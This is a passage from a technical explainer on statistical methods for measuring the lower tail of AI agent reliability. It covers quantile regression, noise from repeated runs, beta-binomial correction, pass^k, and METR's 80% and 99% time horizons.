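Two fitted slopes almost always differ, even if the whole distribution moves up together and the true lines are parallel. The analyst therefore tests the hypothesis that b(0.1) = b(0.5). Koenker and Bassett proposed a test of this kind in 1982 to check for unequal spread. The analyst divides the difference between the slopes by its standard error, allowing for the correlation between the two slope estimates, since both come from the same data. Finding that the median's slope is significantly above zero and the tenth percentile's is not doesn't show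 that the slopes differ, because fitted slopes of 5 and 3 with different standard errors can produce that result even if the true slopes are the same.

Adrian and colleagues also made the comparison by simulation, generating 1,000 artificial datasets from a linear model with normal errors and looking at the range of slopes. The slopes on financial conditions estimated from the real data were outside this range at both ends of the distribution, but the slopes on current growth were not.

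Slope estimates are less certain in the tail than in the middle because fewer data points lie near the fitted line. For normal data, the standard error is 1.4 times the median's at τ = 0.1 and 2.3 times at τ = 0.02. Matching the median's precision at τ = 0.02 therefore takes about five times as many conditions. Even rarer failures need the methods for extreme quantiles.

Suppose a developer makes eight releases, one every six months, and tests each on a fresh sample of 500 conditions whose success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the conditions are independent, the standard error of the slope is about 0.35 points a year at the median and 0.47 at the tenth percentile. If the tenth percentile improved 2 points a year more slowly than the median, the difference would be easy to see.

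But benchmark conditions are rarely independent. For example, twenty variants of one web-shop task tend to be hard or easy together. Suppose the 500 conditions come in 25 families of 20, and falling below the fitted line has a correlation of 0.3 between conditions in the same family. The standard errors are then 2.6 times as large. The tenth percentile's slope has a standard error of about 1.2 points a year, so a lag of 2 points a year can no longer be distinguished from zero.

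The usual remedy is to bootstrap by family. The analyst redraws whole families at random with replacement, refits both lines, records the difference between the slopes, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval for the lag. If every release is run under the same conditions, the analyst should keep each condition's results from all releases together when redrawing. If the data include systems from several developers, the analyst has to redraw developers as well, since one developer's successive models share training data and methods. With only four or five developers, the interval will probably be too narrow because there are so few to redraw.

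### Crossing lines and the wrong quantile

Each τ has its own fitted line, so the lines can cross. Suppose the line for the tenth percentile starts at 30% and rises by 6 points a year, while the median's starts at 50% and rises by 2. The lines meet after five years. After six, the fitted tenth percentile is 66% and the fitted median is 62%, which is impossible because the tenth percentile can't exceed the median.

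The quickest way to repair crossed lines is to sort the fitted values at each date, which would make 62% the tenth percentile and 66% the median. An analyst can also fit all the lines together and require them to stay in order. Adrian and colleagues fitted a smooth, possibly lopsided distribution to four estimated quantiles in each quarter, and the quantiles of a single distribution can't cross. None of these repairs fixes the cause. When lines cross within the range of the data, usually a straight line is the wrong shape or there are too few conditions. Crossing outside that range means little, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, but it is another reason not to extrapolate a lag far into the future.

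Adding explanatory variables is a less visible mistake. When release date is the only explanatory variable, the line at τ = 0.1 follows the worst tenth of all conditions. If the analyst adds task length, the same τ refers to the worst tenth among tasks of equal length. This conditional quantile describes tasks that are unusually hard for their length, some of which are short and fairly easy.

Suppose half the conditions are short tasks with success rates spread evenly from 60 to 80%, and half are long tasks with rates spread evenly from 20 to 40%. A new release adds 10 points to every short task and nothing to any long one. The tenth percentile rises from 62 to 72% among short tasks but stays at 24% over all tasks. A regression that controls for length and assumes one common time trend would combine the two groups' trends, and could show progress in the lower tail even though the tenth percentile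 over all tasks had not moved.

Unlike means, quantiles within groups don't average to the overall quantile, so a quantile regression that adjusts for other variables may no longer estimate the overall quantile. For a question about the worst conditions overall, the safe choice is to leave those variables out and keep the mix of conditions fixed across releases. If the mix has changed, reweighting the conditions to a common mix keeps the overall quantile as the target. Unconditional quantile regression, a variant used in economics, adjusts for other variables while still estimating the overall quantile.

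### The upper edge of model scores

The largest use of quantile regression on AI benchmarks so far is *Prescriptive Scaling*, a study of the 0.98 quantile of model scores. Zhang and colleagues wanted to tell developers what score they could reach with a given amount of compute after fine-tuning (later training that adapts a general model to its uses). They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026, with scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

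They give good reasons for not using the best score at each level of compute. The maximum rises as people train more models, even when the underlying distribution is unchanged, and a single freak result can determine it. One model derived from the small Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on a set of reasoning tasks where the next-best derivative scored 0.36. The same objection applies to using the worst score, because the worst condition in a benchmark will tend to look worse as the benchmark grows.

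Zhang and colleagues replaced the pinball loss with a smooth version,

(1/κ) log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)u, with κ = 50,

which rounds off the kink at zero and makes the fit easier to compute. On scores between 0 and 1, it never differs from the pinball loss by more than 0.014. In place of a straight line they fitted an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and β can't be negative. The curve never falls, and it levels off at y₀ + L, so it avoids the impossible predictions of a straight line.

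To test the curves, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If the curve is right, 98% of the later models should be at or below it. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the actual share and the intended 98% for each of the four kinds of curve they compared.

| Curve | Same period | Next period |
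|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.84 | 2.21 |

On four of the six benchmarks, the gap for the S-shaped curve stayed within 2 points from one period to the next, and Zhang and colleagues call these boundaries stable. But the curve is meant to leave only 2% of models above it, so a shortfall of 2 points means that twice as many models beat it as intended. The gap can't exceed 2 points in the other direction, because no more than 100% of models can be below the curve. An evaluator who fits a tail should compare the error with the size of the tail, and by that standard these results are decent but not tight.

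Mathematics was the clearest exception. A larger share of later models than intended beat the earlier curve, so the attainable score at a given amount of compute was rising. Among newly tested models, this happened mainly at high compute. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the 0.98 quantile in log-odds against model size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on hard mathematics problems, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The rise in mathematics at a fixed model size can be consistent with gains mainly at high compute, because developers can train a small model on more data, which takes more compute.

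Testing thousands of models is expensive, so the last part of the work presents a scheme for choosing which ones to skip. The scheme sets the cost of testing a model in proportion to its size. It first fits a rough curve to a few models, such as those with the least and the most compute. It then keeps adding the model that would reduce the curve's uncertainty most per unit of cost, with a bonus for ranges of compute where few models have been tested. About 20% of the full budget recovered nearly the same curves, and on two benchmarks 5% was enough.

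### Why the unit has to change

Setting τ = 0.02 on the same data would give the lower tail of scores across models. Many checkpoints in the collection are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, including 167 from Llama 3 8B in the first period alone. All versions of one base model count as having the same compute, so the spread of scores at that level of compute comes largely from differences in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning raises scores most on mathematics and instruction following, so on those benchmarks especially, the 0.02 quantile would describe badly tuned models.

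If that quantile rose over time, hobbyists would be making fewer bad models. The rise wouldn't show how models perform under hard conditions, because each data point is a model's average score over all the questions.

Measuring a lower-tail lag requires each data point to be the success rate of one system in one condition, labelled with the system's release date. If an analyst pools every model released in a quarter, weak models will fill the lower tail along with hard conditions, and a change in the number of weak models would look like a change in performance under hard conditions. It is cleaner to use one system per date, such as a developer's flagship or the best system available at the time, and to test them all under the same conditions.

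Nobody appears to have published a regression of low quantiles of condition-level success on release date. The closest is *Prescriptive Scaling*, which regresses on size and date but follows the upper tail of models. Any organisation that keeps per-task results for successive releases could run the lower-tail regression with standard software.

Eight releases tested on 500 conditions would give 4,000 data points but only eight dates, so one release that did unusually well or badly in the hard conditions could tilt the tenth-percentile line, however many conditions there are. Refitting the line without each release in turn shows how much the slope depends on that release. Noise in the observed success rates also spreads out both tails, so the lowest rates will partly reflect bad luck.

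## Separating real weak spots from run-to-run luck

The regressions in the previous section used success rates, which testers can only estimate by running each condition several times. Running each condition once and fitting the tenth percentile to the raw results, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, would take fewer runs but show very little. A quantile of zeros and ones is either zero or one, so Q(0.1) is 0 when at least 10% of runs fail and 1 when fewer do. If a system's pass rate improves from 40% to 89%, its tenth percentile stays at 0, and at 91% it jumps to 1. For a given overall failure rate, Q(0.1) is the same whether the failures occur in every condition or in just a few.

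Repeated runs give each condition an observed success rate, and quantiles of those rates can change more gradually than quantiles of single pass/fail results. The rates are still coarse, since five runs allow only six possible values. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2026) found that standard confidence intervals for quantiles work with as few as 10 to 25 repeated training runs, but its methods assume a continuous score.

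The main cost of using observed rates is noise. Take 500 conditions that all have a true success rate of 80%, with five runs each. The chance that a condition shows two successes or fewer is

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.058.

About 29 conditions will therefore score 40% or less, even though none is a real weak spot. The observed tenth percentile will be about 60%, and the worst tenth of conditions will average about 47%.

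### Noise can hide a lag or create one

*Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models* (Hausman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that random error in the outcome biases quantile regression, although it doesn't bias the slope of an ordinary regression. The error pulls the slopes at low and high quantiles towards the median's slope, so the quantiles seem to differ less than they do. In one simulation from the 2019 working-paper version, the true slopes were 1.11 at τ = 0.1 and 2.46 at τ = 0.9, but quantile regression on noisy outcomes estimated 1.37 and 2.11 on average. Noise would likewise make a lag in the lower tail look smaller than it is.

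Hausman and colleagues correct for this by estimating the error's distribution together with the slopes. They assume that this distribution is the same everywhere and doesn't depend on the true outcome. Su (2026), in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, explains that such an error distorts every quantile in the same way, so the distortion can be removed.

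Success rates don't meet this assumption. With n runs, the standard deviation of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. For five runs, that is 22 percentage points at p = 50%, 13 at 90%, and zero at 100%. The correction also needs a continuous explanatory variable, which eight release dates only roughly approximate.

The noise can also create a lag because it depends on the true rate. The table assumes many conditions with the same true rate and five runs each.

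| True rate in every condition (%) | Average observed rate, worst tenth (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 90 | 62 |

When every condition improves from 10% to 50%, the observed worst tenth gains only 14 points and seems to lag severely. When every condition improves from 50% to 90%, the observed worst tenth gains 48 points and seems to be catching up. Neither pattern is real, because every condition improves by 40 points in both cases.

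### Estimating the spread of the true rates

The simplest remedy is more runs. With 20 runs per condition, only about one in 10,000 conditions with a true rate of 80% would score 40% or less. But halving the noise takes four times as many runs, and even with 20 runs, the observed tenth percentile across such conditions would be 70%.

An evaluator with few runs can estimate how much of the spread is noise and subtract it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the formula

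variance of true rates = variance of observed rates − W/n,

where W is the average over conditions of p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1), and p̂ is the observed rate. In the example with 500 conditions, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.032 and W is about 0.16. Since 0.16/5 is also 0.032, the formula correctly finds no spread in the true rates. It assumes that runs of the same condition are independent and have a constant success rate.

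Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Most of the spread between problems was therefore real, and even unlimited repetition would have made the confidence interval for the median model's average score only 14% narrower than it was with a single run per problem. Repeated runs were still needed to separate the spread of true pass rates from noise, but two or three per problem were enough for a usable estimate of that spread. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their outputs more repeatable, so the results might not carry over to settings that produce more variable outputs.

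A variance alone doesn't give the tenth percentile. For that, an evaluator can use a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The evaluator fits a and b to all the conditions together. The corrected estimate for a condition with c successes in n runs is then

(a + c) / (a + b + n).

This formula moves each observed rate towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the true rates vary less. If the true rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, then a = 12 and b = 3, and a condition with two successes in five has a corrected estimate of 70%. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the corrected estimate for the same condition is 45%, because conditions with very low true rates are more common.

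The corrected estimates are good guesses about single conditions, but sorting them gives the wrong tail. For a = 12, b = 3 and five runs, the three distributions are:

| Distribution | Standard deviation (points) | Tenth percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 20 | 60 |
| True rates | 10 | 66 |
| Corrected estimates | 5 | 75 |

The evaluator should read the tenth percentile from the fitted beta distribution instead.

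The correction works because it uses data from all the conditions to estimate each one's success rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a model that gives each prompt its own beta distribution and estimates how many prompts have a true rate above some threshold. If an evaluator modeled the 500 conditions separately in this way, starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely, the models would place an expected 80 conditions below 50%, even though all 500 have a true rate of 80%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the alternative, partial pooling, as a middle course between treating all items as identical and treating each one alone.

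Pooling can hide a real weak spot, though. A beta distribution can't represent a small cluster of conditions with 20% success next to a large one with 90%, so the model will overestimate success rates in the small cluster. An evaluator who suspects such a cluster before testing should make it a separate group, or stratum, with its own fit. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. That assumption seems risky here, because two flight-booking tasks may have nearly identical descriptions even if only one of the websites has pop-ups.

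### Using results from other systems

Results from other systems can also help to identify bad luck. If a new version fails three of five runs in a condition where twenty other systems nearly always succeed, luck is a more likely explanation than it would be if they all struggled. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, formalise this. A common version is

log-odds of success = α − βθ,

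where α is the system's ability, θ is the condition's difficulty, and β is a slope shared by all systems.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a model of this kind to METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR is a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person and on which family of similar tasks it belongs to. Each system's success rate on each task can also vary around the value predicted from the system's ability and the task's difficulty.

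Because the formula above gives every release the same slope, a new release with a higher α gains the same log-odds in every condition, so the model rules out a lower-tail lag on that scale. An evaluator who used it to reduce noise in the success rates before testing for a lag would erase part of any lag. The evaluator could instead let β differ between releases, so that a lag appears as a steeper slope for the newer one, or estimate the difficulties only from systems that aren't part of the comparison.

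### Two agents with the same average

Besides pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If a condition has c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and k can't exceed n. The evaluator then averages over conditions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the first estimator to Chen and colleagues and the second to Yao and colleagues. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains pass@k as the share of tasks that an agent would solve at least once if someone picked k of its recorded runs at random.

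With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% |
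| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Tenth percentile over tasks | 80% | 0% |

B scores far higher than A on pass^5, but it is useless to someone who needs one of its unsolved tasks, while a user of A can nearly always succeed by retrying. For a fixed mean, pass^k is highest when all the failures are in the same few tasks, so it can't substitute for a lower-tail measure. Neither can the outcome-consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks and gives 0.36 for A and a perfect 1 for B.

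Pass^k is more informative when used with the mean. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes comparing pass^k with the k-th power of the average success rate. The gap is zero for A and 0.47 for B. A large gap shows that the runs don't behave like independent draws with one common success rate, but it doesn't show whether this is because the tasks differ or because the runs influence each other.

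Real agents come close to both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18%. GPT-6 Astra had a mean success rate of 58% and a pass^20 of 47%. If its success rate had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so Astra is much closer to B. Both pass^20 figures are probably somewhat high, because the benchmark uses the plug-in estimator, which raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.36 rather than zero.

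### Runs that agree too often

METR's data show the same concentration. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by system and task and found that in 83% of the groups, every run passed or every run failed. If the runs were independent and a system's success rate depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60%.

One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, in which case the weak spots are real and each task's runs can still be independent. The other is that the runs share something temporary, such as a server fault, in which case some of the weak spots are false.

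Faults that affect several runs at once can look like real weak spots. If testers launch all five runs of a condition together, and 3% of these batches hit an outage that makes every run fail, about 15 of 500 conditions will show a success rate of zero. With independent runs and a true success rate of 80%, the expected number is 0.16. A beta-binomial model assumes independent runs, so it would treat most of those 15 as real weak spots. Timing can cause milder versions of the problem. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of runs failed by exceeding a time limit, and they note that identical code can exceed the limit in one submission but not in another.

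Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested METR's data for shared faults by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Shared faults would make runs in the same batch agree more often. He found no clear excess, with estimated correlations of −0.04 in the newer data release and 0.01 in the older one. But in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected the excess only 5 to 13% of the time. It would probably miss the outage in the example above, which produces a correlation of about 0.11.

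Testers can limit the problem by spreading each condition's runs over different days and machines. They should also log infrastructure errors and repeat every affected run, by a rule set in advance. Repeating only the runs that failed would inflate the success rates. None of this helps with a fault that persists across all batches, such as a broken tool.

### Retesting the worst conditions

A developer might list the old version's worst conditions and check whether the new version does better on them. In the example with 500 conditions at 80%, the 29 conditions that showed 40% or less averaged 38%. If the developer runs the same system on them again, they will average about 80%, an apparent gain of 42 points with no change to the system. This regression to the mean can make the worst conditions seem to catch up with the rest.

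If the developer instead picks the new version's worst conditions and looks up their old scores, the error is reversed, and about 29 conditions will seem to have gotten much worse.

The remedy is to choose the conditions with one set of runs, then measure both versions, including the baseline, with fresh runs. If fresh runs are too expensive, the corrected estimate from the beta-binomial model predicts the retest score. With a = 12 and b = 3, a condition that showed 40% should average 70% on a retest, so only a result well above 70% would suggest improvement.

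Comparing the tenth percentiles of the two versions avoids this error because the evaluator sorts each version's results separately, so each tail includes that version's own unlucky runs. The distortions from noise described earlier still apply.

### Wrong answer keys

Some conditions have low success rates because the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. By one reported count, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, contain errors. Not every error makes a task impossible, but if five tasks in a set of 50 are scored so that every correct answer fails, the tenth percentile stays at zero for any system that solves them correctly. The average can still rise as systems improve on the other 45, so the result looks the same as a real lag in the lower tail.

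More runs don't help when a grading error makes a correct answer fail every time. Hierarchical and item-response models will estimate a very high difficulty for the task. Warning signs include a task that no system passes and one that weak systems pass more often than strong ones.

Deleting every task that all systems fail would remove real weak spots along with any faulty tasks. Zhao simulated a filter that dropped tasks that all or none of the other models solved. The filter biased his estimates of how the risk of failure changes during a task by 0.15 to 0.32, compared with about 0.02 at most without it. It is safer to have a person check the task, the answer key and a few of the failed attempts, and remove the task only if the key is wrong. The check should include some tasks that systems always pass, because a faulty key can also accept wrong answers and hide a weak spot.

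## The length of task an agent completes at high reliability

An evaluator can also fix a success rate and find the longest task on which an agent still reaches it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) called this length the agent's time horizon. METR, where they did the work, has since published time horizons for many leading models. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent's own running time.

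Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 software tasks, the shortest a matter of seconds and the longest about 30 hours. They then fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In log-odds this is a straight line against the logarithm of length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success probability p:

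horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the formula gives h, the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8 it gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 46 minutes. The shallower the curve, the further apart the two horizons are.

The success rate in this formula is an average over all tasks of a given length, so a horizon isn't a quantile over conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour could fail every time on a fifth of one-hour tasks.

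### The same growth rate, a wider gap in hours

In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the error of the estimates.

Equal doubling times mean that the ratio between the two horizons stays constant. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, three doublings later the horizons are 8 hours and 1 hour 36 minutes. The gap between them grows from 48 minutes to 6 hours 24 minutes, but stays the same on a logarithmic scale. The delay in calendar time is also constant. With a ratio of 5, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months, after the 50% horizon does.

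Newer models don't obviously keep to that ratio.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

The first row uses the original task suite, and the other two use the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. The Opus 4.5 figures predate a correction that METR made in March. If the figures are taken at face value, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold from the first row to the last and the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, so the 80% horizon would lag even on a logarithmic scale. METR nevertheless describes the two trends as very similar, and the modelling choices discussed below can account for most of the rise in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

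The underlying measurements are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already completed most of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Opus 4.6 is therefore about the last model for which both horizons fall within the range the tasks cover.

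Success rates do not always fall as tasks get longer, although the logistic curve assumes they do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks and about half of the 4-to-16-hour ones.

### From a constant failure rate to a falling one

Much useful work needs reliability above 80%. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure a horizon even at 95% reliability, so any figure for 99% is extrapolated from whichever curve the analyst chose.

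Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, the success rate decays like a radioactive sample and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and

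horizon at p = (50% horizon) × ln p / ln 0.5.

If the hazard (the chance of failure per unit of task length) is constant, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them ruins the whole, which would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer. A constant hazard would also explain why the horizons have equal doubling times, since halving the hazard doubles every horizon. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two more years.

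Ord noticed early on that human performance didn't fit a constant hazard rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard rate would put their success rate at 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%.

The statistical challenge came from Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. It adds a parameter κ that lets the hazard change during the task:

success rate = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^κ).

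The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He also wrote that κ had hardly changed as models improved. If so, the ratio between the horizons has hardly changed either, because under this curve it depends only on κ.

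The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 8.7 min |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 1 h 46 min | 38 min | 1.9 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s |

For tasks between one and 20 hours, the logistic and Weibull curves in the table never differ by more than 3 percentage points, so it would take a great many tasks in that range to tell them apart. Yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost four. Ord reports a factor of about 20 for the fits to METR's data. The logistic curve fitted that data slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

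In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

The curves so far relate success to task length alone. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refits METR's data with an item-response model, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then be defined in two ways. The typical horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which its average success rate across all tasks of that length is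 80%.

Suppose an agent attempts three equally common kinds of one-hour task, with log-odds of success of −2, 2 and 6, which correspond to success rates of 12%, 88% and 99.8%. The average is only 67%, well below the middle rate of 88%, because the hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it. If the log-odds were −4, 0 and 4, the middle rate and the average would both be 50%. The two definitions therefore agree at 50% but differ at 80%.

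| System | METR's 80% horizon (min) | Moss, typical (min) | Moss, marginal (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 21 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | about 110 | 5 |

Moss argued that the marginal figure is the one that matters in practice and that METR's 80% horizons were therefore roughly ten times too long. His model shortens the 80% horizon without changing its doubling time. How the horizon will grow is a separate uncertainty, because four growth curves fitted the data about equally well. The marginal 80% horizon reaches one month of work in October 2030 if growth is exponential, but in January 2029 under one of the faster curves.

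METR's researchers disputed the claim in the discussion below the post. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length, so hard tasks already flatten the curve and the result is closer to the marginal definition. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, though he doubted that it was marginal. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had calculated marginal horizons with his own Bayesian model and found recent ones about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks whose lengths are guesses, so errors in the guesses would count as extra variation in difficulty.

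A later calculation by Barry supports METR. He estimated the marginal success rate directly by drawing a smoothed average of Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at each task length, without assuming any particular curve or spread of difficulties. The average crosses 80% at a little over an hour, which is close to METR's logistic figure and far from a tenth of it.

### How much the published horizons depend on modelling

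That calculation is part of a sensitivity analysis that Barry published through METR in March 2026. The analysis began with a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but generally raised 80% horizons.

Barry then tried other changes, mostly on Opus 4.6, because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks and the data constrained it least. The table shows some of the results. The figures marked "about" follow from METR's adjustments.

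| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Same curve, every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | just over 2 h | 4 |
| Same curve, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5 |

For the second row, Barry replaced the model's few failures on short tasks with successes, and its 50% horizon fell by three hours even though its record was now strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a model does fail some of them, the curve must become shallower everywhere to fit those failures. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore more than double the ratio of the 50% horizon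 to the 80% horizon.

These slips may be exactly what an operator should worry about, but a logistic curve misplaces them by spreading them over tasks of every length. Barry also tried a curve with a 99.5% ceiling, so that the agent fails at least 0.5% of the time however short the task is. That curve still has a 99% horizon, but a curve with a 98.5% ceiling would have none, because the agent would not reach 99% reliability on even the shortest tasks.

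For the third row, Barry first estimated that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true task length, and about 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the best models' 50% horizons. To estimate the effect, he added further noise to the lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warned against relying on the exact figures.

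When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the model's high scores on a few public research-engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. Barry concluded that most reasonable choices give estimates within METR's wide confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

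### One slope for every model

Barry also tested which curve best predicts results left out of the fit. He removed one family of similar tasks from one model's results, refitted each curve, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family and model. The logistic curve with a single slope β for all models did best on both of his error measures. Nguyen and Fithian compared this curve with METR's, which gives each model its own slope, and found the single-slope curve better on 11 of 12 such measures.

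But a shared slope partly determines the result in advance, as it does in item-response models. If β is the same for every model, the 50% horizon is always 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate regardless of the data.

The better prediction also doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. Estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise, so a shared slope can predict better even when the true slopes differ, if they differ by less than the error in estimating them. A more useful test would let β change steadily with release date. This adds only one parameter, rather than one for each model, and if β declined over time, the 80% horizon would be shrinking relative to the 50% horizon.

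Kwa points out that when each model has its own slope, its curve still has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't measured independently of the rest of the curve. If a model improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time, the curve can become shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even if nothing has changed on shorter tasks.

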